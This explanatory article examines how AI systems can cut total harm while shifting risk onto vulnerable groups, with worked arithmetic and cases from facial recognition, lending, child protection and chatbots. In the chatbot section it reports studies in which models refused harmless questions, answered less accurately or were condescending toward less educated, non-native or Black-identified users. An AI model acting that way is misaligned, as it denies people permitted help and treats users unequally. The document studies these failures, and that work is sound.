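# Detecting harm shifted onto vulnerable groups when AI lowers aggregate risk

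## How total harm can fall while one group's risk rises

Most safety claims about artificial intelligence (AI) concern a total or an average, such as crashes per million miles or missed diagnoses per thousand patients. A system that lowers this figure does less harm overall than whatever people used before, but it can still do more harm to some people, and the figure will not show this. Researchers who study this pattern want to know how to identify those people, measure the added harm to them, and weigh it against the gain to everyone else. They borrow from epidemiology and welfare economics. Analysts of safety regulation described much the same pattern for cars and power stations in the 1980s and 1990s.

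In an invented example, a clinic serves 1,000,000 people, 900,000 in group A and 100,000 in group B. The harm that an AI system might prevent is a serious illness that the clinic fails to catch in time. The clinic can continue without AI or adopt one of two systems, X and Y.

| | Cases per 1,000 in group A | Cases per 1,000 in group B | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 11,000 |
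| System X | 5 | 26 | 7,100 |
| System Y | 7 | 16 | 7,900 |

System X prevents a net 3,900 cases, a cut of 35%. Cases in group A fall by half, from 9,000 to 4,500, but the rate in group B rises by 30%, so 600 more people in that group suffer the harm. System Y prevents 3,100 cases, a cut of 28%, and leaves neither group worse off. Judged only by total harm, X is better by 800 cases.

The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so under System X it changes by 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (+6) = −3.9 cases per 1,000. The smaller a group is, the more its rate can rise without raising the total, so a lower total is weaker evidence that small groups are safe. If group A's gain stayed the same, group B's rate could climb from 20 to 65 per 1,000 before the total returned to 11,000. If B made up 1% of the population instead of 10%, its rate could rise by 495 per 1,000, or nearly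 half the group, and the total would still be no higher than before.

### The basic terms

Aggregate risk is expected harm summed or averaged over everyone affected, whoever bears it. In the example, aggregate risk without AI is 11,000 cases, or 11 per 1,000 people. A group harm rate is the number of harmful events in a group divided by that group's exposure, which can be measured in people, decisions, conversations or, for driverless cars, miles.

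The baseline is what would happen without the AI system, which may differ from last year's figure. If group B's only clinic was about to close and the group's rate would have reached 26 anyway, System X did not harm group B, even though the rate rose after the system arrived. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, makes the same point about labourers who clean up toxic waste sites. The clean-up adds to their risk only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the work they would otherwise have done.

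A risk shift is a fall in aggregate risk together with a rise in at least one group's harm rate above the baseline. System X produces one. The word "shift" describes the accounts and implies nothing about the mechanism: no particular case that X prevents in group A has to turn up again in group B. System Y produces an uneven gain, in which every group's harm rate falls but some fall by less. Group A's rate drops by 30% under Y and group B's by 20%. (In cases per 1,000 it is A that gains less, 3 against 4, so ratios and differences can disagree even about who came off worse.)

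Neither term refers to a disparity that existed before deployment. Group B's rate was already twice group A's. That may well be an injustice, and a reason to want a system that helps B most, but the AI did not cause it. An evaluator who compared the two groups only after deployment would find B worse off than A under both systems, 26 against 5 and 16 against 7, and could easily conclude that X and Y share the same fault. The evaluator can tell the systems apart only by comparing each group with its own baseline.

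Disparities in the side effects of care can be mistaken for a risk shift. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Wiener summarises, examined more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State for injuries caused by medical care. Such injuries occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays. With other factors held constant, they were more common among older patients, among uninsured patients and in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods. These disparities are troubling, but they do not establish a risk shift, because the same patients may have gained more from treatment than they lost by it. Finding out would require an estimate of how they would have fared without the care.

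### What makes a group vulnerable

A risk shift can leave any group worse off, including a prosperous one. It is most concerning when the group is vulnerable, meaning that its members are more exposed to a harm, more damaged by it, or less able to avoid, contest or recover from it. Each of these conditions calls for different evidence.

Exposure is how often someone encounters the hazard. A courier who cycles through traffic all day encounters more cars than an office worker who cycles on Sundays. Susceptibility is how much damage the same event does to different people. A fall that bruises a thirty-year-old can break an eighty-year-old's hip. The capacity to avoid, contest or recover from harm matters both before and after the event. When an automated check wrongly stops two people's welfare payments, the one with savings and a lawyer in the family spends some weeks sorting it out, while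 the one with neither may be evicted.

An evaluator can accidentally erase all three from the data. Measuring harm per mile rather than per person removes the effect of the courier's long hours in traffic. Counting falls rather than broken bones hides differences in susceptibility. A plain count of stopped payments records each one the same way whoever suffers it, so it leaves out recovery. In the running example, group B's higher starting rate suggests more exposure or more susceptibility, but an evaluator cannot tell which from the rates alone.

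### The older idea from risk regulation

In an early general account, *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Chris Whipple of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that health and safety rules can reduce risk or simply move it "from one risk bearer to another". One of Whipple's cases was Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani's analysis of nine systems for controlling the liquid and gas that nuclear plants release in normal operation, six of them in use in French reactors. For eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received a radiation dose larger than the reduction in the public's dose, and for two the ratio was 400 to 1. Another case was the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that safety devices in cars had saved drivers' lives, but that extra pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had cancelled nearly all of the gain. Whipple acknowledged that other researchers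 disputed that result.

Neither case is quite a risk shift, because the total dose rose in the eight French systems and total harm barely moved on Peltzman's figures. The difference matters for the remedy. Whipple wanted regulators to judge a measure by its net risk and also to disclose the transfers it involves. A regulator looking at net radiation dose would have had grounds to object to the eight French systems, but would approve System X because its net effect is excellent. Only the disclosure would reveal the effect on group B. Whipple did not think every transfer was wrong. Workers and the public bear risk under different conditions of information, consent and compensation, so a dose that an informed and paid technician accepts is not obviously comparable with one that falls on a neighbour.

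*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) supplied the terms that specialists still use. The target risk is the one a measure aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any risk the measure increases in the process. The book divides tradeoffs into four kinds, based on whether the countervailing risk is the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, sets out all four.

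| | Falls on the same people | Falls on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of risk | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

An offset reduces the original gain, as when people drive fuel-efficient cars further because they are cheaper to run. Substitution gives the same people a different risk. Less chlorine in drinking water, for example, lowers the risk of cancer but raises the risk of waterborne disease. Transfer moves the same risk to other people. Esty mentions a well-organised neighbourhood that fights off a waste incinerator, which is then built in a neighbourhood with less political influence. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, apply the term to strict national rules that drive a hazardous industry into a country with weaker ones. Transformation changes both the risk and the people who bear it, as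 when cleaning up a toxic site prevents some cancers among nearby residents but leads to the deaths of some labourers in accidents.

System X belongs in the transfer cell, but a risk transfer is not the same as a risk shift. The typology classifies side effects by the type of harm and where it occurs, regardless of whether total harm falls, rises or stays the same. A risk shift requires total harm to fall, so identifying one means adding up the harms. That is easy for a transfer, where the harm is the same on both sides. For a transformation, the analyst must first decide how many accidental deaths equal one death from cancer. People do not treat the two as equal, and in one survey that Wiener cites, respondents preferred the fatal injury to the fatal cancer by a factor of about two.

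The passenger-side airbag is a real example that fits the definition well. According to American government data from 1997, which Wiener reports, these airbags had by then saved 332 passengers and killed 52 who would otherwise have lived. Of those 52, 49 were children. A separate analysis found that the airbag raised a front-seat child's risk of death by between 21% and 88%. Deaths therefore fell by a net 280 while one group's risk rose, measured against an unusually clear baseline. Susceptibility and lack of choice both played a part, as twelve of the children were babies in rear-facing seats who had no say in where an adult had put them. The net benefit also looks less favourable in years of life than in lives, because a child who dies loses more years than an adult does.

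The harm airbags did to children could be reduced while still saving adults. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) describes the remedy as a combination of putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the occupant.

According to Esty's summary, Graham and Wiener argue that regulators so often missed such effects partly because of an "omitted voice", meaning that the people who bear the countervailing risk fall outside the agency's remit or are too scattered to make themselves heard. An agency with one target can cause this harm without anyone intending it, because it measures progress against that target.

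Two objections to the framework apply equally to AI. The first is that its examples are often conjecture. According to Lofstedt and Schlag, Steffen Hansen and colleagues argued in 2008 that many supposed tradeoffs were not real, and that the deaths of clean-up workers in particular were hypothetical because no statistics on them existed. Graham and Wiener replied that their critics' own data contained many cases worth a regulator's attention. The second objection, from Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), is that the method counts the harmful side effects of regulation but ignores the beneficial ones, which biases it against regulating at all. In his later essay, Wiener accepts that a full analysis must include both. Anyone who alleges that an AI system has shifted risk onto a group therefore needs to show a measured rise in that group's harm rate, not just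 a plausible story, and should count the group's gains from the system as well as its losses.

Even a complete count of harms doesn't show who bears them. As a first approximation, the 1998 paper defines the ideal policy as the one with the largest reduction in target risk minus the increase in countervailing risk. That is 4,500 − 600 = 3,900 cases for System X and 3,100 − 0 = 3,100 for System Y, so X ranks higher, whether the 600 people are the best or the worst placed to cope. Wiener seems to have recognized this problem, since the same paper suggests that good government may owe special concern to the involuntary victims of countervailing risks, though it doesn't quantify that concern.

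### The questions in order

An evaluation of System X has to settle five questions, and the order matters because each answer relies on the earlier ones.

If the clinic had never recorded who belongs to group B, it would see only a 35% improvement from System X. In *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, a paper on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025) recommend that analysts list the good and bad effects of every option before weighing any of them, partly because this helps identify groups that decision-makers have disregarded.

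Each group needs its own baseline. Group B's rise from 20 to 26 means little unless the evaluator knows that the figure would have stayed at 20 without the AI.

How sure we can be that the risk rose depends on the size of the group. In 100,000 people, the rise amounts to 600 extra cases, far too many to attribute to chance. In a group of 500, the same two rates would give 10 cases and 13, a difference that chance often produces.

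To judge how unequally harm is spread, the evaluator has to reduce the group rates to a summary measure, and the choice of measure can change which group appears to have done worse, as it did with System Y.

Wiener and colleagues point out that a countervailing risk, such as the added harm to group B, does not by itself rule out a policy. It may be small compared with the gain, or it may be a reason to choose a different design that still reduces the target risk. Some analysts would apply equity weights, multipliers that make harm to worse-off people count for more in the total. Whether the added harm is acceptable also depends heavily on the alternatives. If the only alternative to System X were no AI, its defenders could weigh 4,500 fewer cases in group A against 600 more in group B. Compared with System Y, X results in 1,800 fewer cases in A but 1,000 more in B, so the argument for X is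 much weaker once Y is available.

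## How prediction and screening systems move harm between groups

A risk shift like the one System X produces at the clinic can result from how engineers train a model, the cut-off that turns scores into decisions, predictions that distinguish more finely between people, or a change in who receives a limited service. A single system can combine all four. Knowing which of them caused the shift helps an evaluator decide where to look for the people it made worse off.

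### Training on the average

Engineers usually train a prediction model by adjusting its internal settings until its average error on past records is as small as possible. If θ stands for the settings and L_g(θ) for the average error, or loss, in group g, they minimise

L(θ) = Σ_g (n_g / N) × L_g(θ)

where n_g is the number of records from group g and N is the total. With the clinic's proportions this is 0.9 × L_A + 0.1 × L_B. A change that lowers group A's loss by one point therefore improves the total as long as group B's loss rises by less than nine. The formula has no term for how either group fared before the model arrived.

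The groups' interests conflict only when the same settings cannot suit both. Suppose the model has a single number c to choose, such as the test result at which the clinic calls a patient back. The best value is a for group A and b for group B, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. The average loss, 0.9(c − a)² + 0.1(c − b)², is smallest at c = 0.9a + 0.1b, a tenth of the way from a to b. If doctors had previously used the midpoint, each group's loss was 0.25 times the squared gap between a and b. Training that works as intended then shifts risk from group A to group B. Group A's loss falls to 0.01 times the squared gap and group B's rises to 0.81 times, while the average falls to 0.09 times.

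A model that could learn a separate cut-off for each group would avoid the conflict, provided that the records distinguish the groups and contain enough cases from the smaller one. Often they don't. The weights are also shares of the training records, not of the population. If group B's members rarely see a doctor and supply only 2% of the records, the exchange rate worsens from nine to one to 49 to one. (Some training methods minimise the worst-off group's loss instead.)

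Training a model on average performance can harm a small group, and testing it on average performance can miss that harm. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models for clinical decisions, warns that accuracy can stay high overall while a model performs poorly for a specific group. The formula proves only that training can make results worse for a small group to improve the average. Finding out how often this leaves the group worse off than when doctors or clerks made the decisions requires data.

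### One threshold for everyone

Many systems give each case a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold t. A group's false alarm rate is the share of its harmless cases that score t or more, and its miss rate is the share of its real cases that score less than t. If harmless cases in one group tend to score higher than those in another, the same threshold produces a higher false alarm rate in that group. Raising t reduces false alarms and increases misses in every group, but by amounts that differ between groups.

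Unusually detailed figures are available for the facial recognition software used by British police. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned a test of the software from the National Physical Laboratory and published it in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The laboratory took pictures of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex and across three ethnic groups. When the person's own photograph was among those photographs, failing to return it counted as a miss. When it was absent, any candidate above the threshold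 counted as a false match.

| Threshold | False matches, % (white / Asian / Black) | Misses, % (white / Asian / Black) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6 / 43.7 / 51.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 / 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 / 18.6 / 23.7 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 / 4.0 / 5.5 | 1.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 3.1 / 0.8 / 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.7 / 2.1 / 13.1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts false matches for Black people by nine-tenths and narrows the gap between Black and white false match rates from 39 percentage points to 5.5. The ratio of those rates, however, rises from about 4 to more than 130, so someone who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that the stricter setting was worse for Black people. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the system misses 13.1% of the Black people it should have found, compared with 2.1% of the Asian people.

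The most striking contrast at 0.80 is between Black women, at 9.9%, and white women, at 0.1%. The ratio of about 100 is uncertain because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, and the test included only 60 Black women. But the broader difference between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. Rates in real searches may differ because the test pictures were mostly of good quality and the real database does not have equal numbers from each group.

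The laboratory points out that a false match in a face recognition search harms someone whose photograph is in the database, not the person in the search picture. The person harmed is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search picture, and may become a suspect. A missed match harms other people, such as the victim of an unsolved crime or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

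Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses internal documents to describe what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. Those percentages include both correct and incorrect matches, so we can't tell from them how many genuine identifications the police lost. Officials would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office reported that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only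 at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the ethnic gaps are wide.

The laboratory's results show a disparity between groups, but they don't provide the baseline needed to call it a risk shift. For that, an evaluator would need to know how often police wrongly suspected people in each group when they relied on witnesses and officers' memories. The test did not cover that, or the human checks that come after a match. The dispute over the threshold is easier to assess because the stricter setting can serve as the baseline. Returning to the lower setting exposed every group to more false matches, and on the laboratory's figures it exposed Black and Asian people to many more. Whether total harm fell depends on how many crimes the recovered leads solved and how one weighs a solved crime against a wrongful investigation. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the return to the lower setting would be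 a risk transformation, because a different harm would fall on different people.

It is also unclear how often a false match leads to harm. Home Office rules require a trained operator and an investigator to review each result and look for other evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, although nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A year later the police inspectorate found weaknesses in the checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, describes investigators who did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results.

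Outsiders could not have assessed any of this for more than a year. The deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard about the bias only the week before. Better software might have prevented some of the dispute. The database ran version 5.5 of the program when 5.9 was current, and the vendor told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

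### Predictions that separate people more finely

Harm can also move between groups when a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a lender's old model gives 1,000 borrowers, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, the same 10% risk of default. A new model separates them into 600 people with a 5% risk and 400 with a 17.5% risk. If both models are right on average, the average must stay at 10%, so some borrowers can look safer only if others look riskier. If 560 of the 600 safer borrowers belong to group A, 62% of that group gains from the new model, compared with 40% of group B. The average estimated risk in group B rises from 10% to 12.5%.

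*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), the founding study of this effect, predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. It distinguishes two ways in which a better model can affect racial groups differently. The first is flexibility, where the model captures relationships that a simpler formula misses, such as a debt level that is risky only for people with irregular incomes. The second is triangulation, where a combination of permitted variables reveals a characteristic that the lender has left out, such as race. Removing variables that stand in for race can limit triangulation but leaves flexibility largely unchanged.

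Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. In their simulated credit market, it widened differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mainly because of the models' flexibility. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Whether this is a risk shift depends on which harm the evaluator counts. If the harm is being refused a loan, the result is at most an uneven gain. If the harm is paying more, the simulation points to a risk shift, provided that borrowers as a whole pay less.

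The higher prices come from a model of how lenders would behave, and real lenders may not behave that way. It is also debatable whether a borrower who pays more because the estimate became more accurate is harmed in the same way as someone the police wrongly suspect. Under the old model, that borrower paid too little, at the expense of safer borrowers with the same score, so a defender of the new prices would say they end a hidden subsidy. A critic would reply that the borrower's monthly payment still goes up, and that the higher risk may itself be the result of past discrimination.

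Later studies disagree about how much a better model can help. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson examined a widely used American credit score that predicts less reliably for disadvantaged groups. They traced most of the extra error to thin credit files, which contain too little history to show who is a safe borrower, and concluded that more advanced prediction technology could not fix it. Safe borrowers with thin files would then gain little from a new model. *Credit Scores* (2024), by contrast, reports that a machine-learning score that predicts well even from low-quality data would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably. The two studies disagree about whether thin files lack the necessary information or existing scores don't use it. The 2024 result may differ from the mortgage study's partly because each study compares its new model with a different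 older method, and the choice of method can change whether a model looks good or bad for a group.

### Who gets examined, served or left out

When a service has limited capacity, a system that decides who receives it can harm people even if it makes no errors about them. If the clinic can offer only a fixed number of check-ups and System X directs more of them to group A, illnesses in group B go undetected because nobody checked for them. When a system instead allocates a burden, such as police searches, the people it selects are the ones at risk.

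Who is searched for can matter more than the software's accuracy. The National Physical Laboratory calculated whose photographs would be the top false match at a threshold of 0.70. When the people searched for were evenly divided among the groups, Black women made up 37% of those false matches and white men 4%. When the mix of searches followed national arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%, with no change to the algorithm. Black women were still greatly over-represented, since they account for only about 1% of those arrests.

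Officers in South Wales can also photograph someone with a phone and run the face through a different program. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected for these scans in 2025, against about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting. This makes them about four times as likely as white people to be scanned, or about two and a half times as likely when measured against their 11% share of arrests. Neither comparison provides a baseline. Arrests also reflect whom officers choose to stop, and officers made only 271 scans in the year. The figures show a disparity in who gets scanned, but not whether the scans replaced something worse, such as a trip to the police station to establish someone's identity.

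*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and can investigate only about 30% of them. A statistical model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly selected the households whose scores the teams could see, in a sample of 4,681 children. Workers could ignore the scores. Because both arms ran at the same time, the children whose scores were hidden provide a baseline for what would have happened without the tool.

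With the score available, hospital admissions for injury fell by 29%, from 0.21 per child to about 0.15, among the 3,431 children whom the researchers followed for long enough. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell. Visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which makes it less likely that families were avoiding hospitals for fear of the agency.

The number of investigations stayed the same, so these gains came from choosing different families to investigate. Risk did not shift between the groups the researchers compared, though one might expect it to when more attention to one child leaves less for another. Harm fell for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, all of whom had started with higher levels than other children. The comparison groups also improved, but by less. Disparities in the harm index shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%.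 No single reduction was statistically significant, but together they were very unlikely to be due to chance.

Investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, so Grimon and Mills examined them separately. Black children with lower risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores when workers did not have the score, but the rates were comparable when they did. The researchers found no clear rise in harm among the Black children whom workers then did not investigate, but the trial was too small to rule one out. It included only 170 Black children, and some subgroups in this comparison had as few as 23.

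The result has other limits. The agency's records lacked race for 29% of the children and ethnicity for 34%. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes, and the harm index barely changed in the rest. The tool's main developer also co-led the research programme that included the trial, though the researchers registered their plan in advance and took the main outcomes from hospital records the developers had never had.

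The workers' judgement seems to have affected who gained. They paid more attention to information the model lacked, including the new allegation, and did not investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills estimated the effect of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. That rule would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did. It would have moved the burden of investigation onto those families without reducing the total number of investigations, so on that measure alone it would be a transfer rather than a risk shift. The county could not test the rule directly because the law requires some investigations and forbids others, whatever the score.

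The same kind of tool has a longer history in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies child protection there. Grimon and Mills, citing an earlier version, say that racial disparities in the agency's interventions decreased, but that the findings on children's welfare were less clear. A narrower gap in investigations is welcome if the extra investigations were unnecessary, but it could also mean that the agency now misses children who need help. Only evidence on what later happened to the children in each group can show which is true.

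## Language models that are safer on average but not for every user

The child protection agency in Colorado knew the race of most children in its files, so Grimon and Mills could measure harm group by group. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a harder task because they test models largely on written prompts, which don't include a user's age, income or medical history unless somebody adds them.

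### How a safety score is built

Developers score a model by sending it a fixed set of prompts and having a person or another AI model rate each reply. The headline figure is the average rating or the share of replies rated unsafe. Suppose a test has 900 prompts in standard English and 100 in a dialect, and the old model gives unsafe replies to 8% of each. If a new version cuts the rate to 3% for the standard prompts but raises it to 12% for the dialect prompts, the overall rate falls from 8% to 3.9%. This is a risk shift relative to the old model, with the same arithmetic as for System X. If the test had no dialect prompts, the new version's overall rate would be even lower, at 3%.

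A safety score can also improve because the model refuses more often. A judge that looks only for harmful content will pass every refusal, including a refusal to tell a patient what a pill is for. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how often the model gives unsafe replies and how often it refuses harmless requests for each group.

### Advice without the user's circumstances

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a judge misses when it knows nothing about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally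 safe), once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile.

For a generic user, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". The same replies scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users and 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for high-vulnerability users. For medium-vulnerability users, scores were about a point lower on health questions and no lower on financial ones. The AI Accelerator Institute, an industry website, describes one of the cases, in which a user asks how to lose weight without paying for a gym and the model suggests counting calories and weighing in twice a week. That is ordinary advice for most people, but the user in the profile is a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, and it could trigger a relapse.

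Lower ratings for a small group of vulnerable users would barely change the average. If one user in ten were highly vulnerable and received advice rated a 3, while everyone else's advice rated a 5, the mean would be 4.8.

Users might supply the missing facts themselves, so the researchers also tried prompts that included up to five details from the profile. Scores for high-vulnerability clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Scores did not differ significantly between prompts with the details professionals thought most relevant and prompts with the details users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

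The exact size of the gap depends on the judge, OpenAI's o3, whose ratings the researchers did not check against those of human experts. An AI judge told that someone is vulnerable might mark down almost any advice. The study also doesn't compare chatbot advice with having no advice. A gig worker in debt who cannot afford a financial adviser may do worse alone than with advice that scores a 3. The result shows that a generic score can overstate safety for vulnerable people, but it doesn't show whether chatbots have made those people worse off.

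### When the model knows who is asking

Only the judge saw the profile in the first of those experiments, but in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave the information to the model. They put a short biography before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and compared the answers with the model's answers without a biography. The questions came from SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One experiment used biographies that differed only in education and country.

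| Correct answers, % | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
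| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

The clearest result is that Claude's score dropped 26 points on science questions from less educated Iranians. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. Llama 3, a much smaller model, did worse on science with every biography, and its score for the highly educated American was almost as low as for the less educated Iranian. This looks more like distraction by any extra text than worse treatment of a particular group. Llama 3's scores on TruthfulQA went up.

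When other biographies varied English proficiency and education together, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers and for less educated users, with the largest drop for users who were both. Country of origin on its own mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians on both tests but scored higher on TruthfulQA for Chinese users than with no biography. Pooling all users from outside the United States would have obscured these opposite effects.

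Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography. Neither trait had this effect alone, since the rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners no more often than they refused users without a biography. In one case, Claude declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

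Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. The biographies also border on caricature, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations may gather similar information about their users.

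A model's refusals can also depend on how it learns who the user is. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. The gap almost vanished when the user wrote the request in African American English and stated no identity.

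In Haq and Saldías's counts, Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to a user who said he was Black, 116 to one who wrote in African American English, and 95 to one who wrote standard English and said nothing about himself. The stated identity seems to have triggered the evasive replies, which is a simpler explanation than Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect slips past safety filters. Most of the evasive replies were also not obviously about safety. Only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions such as a request for the full prompt.

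### Languages and fluency

Developers have far more training text in some languages than in others, and safe behaviour learned in English does not always carry over to other languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Stanford research finding that models trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

Newer models have nearly closed at least one gap of this kind. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in several languages, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English, German or Spanish. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% across nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, which leaves little room for differences between languages. But refusal rates don't measure whether the answers in Zulu were as accurate as those in English, and a confident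 wrong answer about medicine may do more damage than a refusal.

People who write to a chatbot in their second language may get worse replies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had an AI translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then compared the replies of 34 models. The replies reproduced the prompts' weak organisation and limited vocabulary, but mostly not their spelling and grammar mistakes. This is a problem for users who want help with organisation or vocabulary. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from the bottom to the top of the scale on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, which is a modest effect, though a writer who is weak in several aspects could lose more. The study measured quality, not safety, and used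 simulated prompts instead of ones written by learners of English.

### Filters that block harmless speech

A safety filter can also fail people by treating their ordinary speech as abuse. The founding study of this problem in text-generating models is *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). It used four methods to make the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Some retrained the model on clean text, and others used a toxicity classifier to steer or select its output.

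Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. One detoxification method multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English (the study's term), but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on African American English than on White-Aligned English, and at the strongest setting of another method it was almost 400 times higher. Crowdworkers judged the detoxified models' outputs less toxic than the original model's but also lower in quality, especially when the prompt was in African American English, in which case the outputs tended to be off topic.

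The fault lay in the filters' training data. Labellers unfamiliar with African American English had often marked it as toxic. Because much genuine abuse names the group it attacks, the filters also learned to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment that suggests a partial remedy. Labellers who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

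Unlike most of the evidence on chatbots, the 2021 study has a clear baseline, the same model before detoxification. It still does not establish a risk shift, because the methods reduced one harm, toxicity, but increased another by lowering quality for everyone, and more for some. Whether speakers of African American English ended up worse off depends on how much usefulness they would give up to see less abuse.

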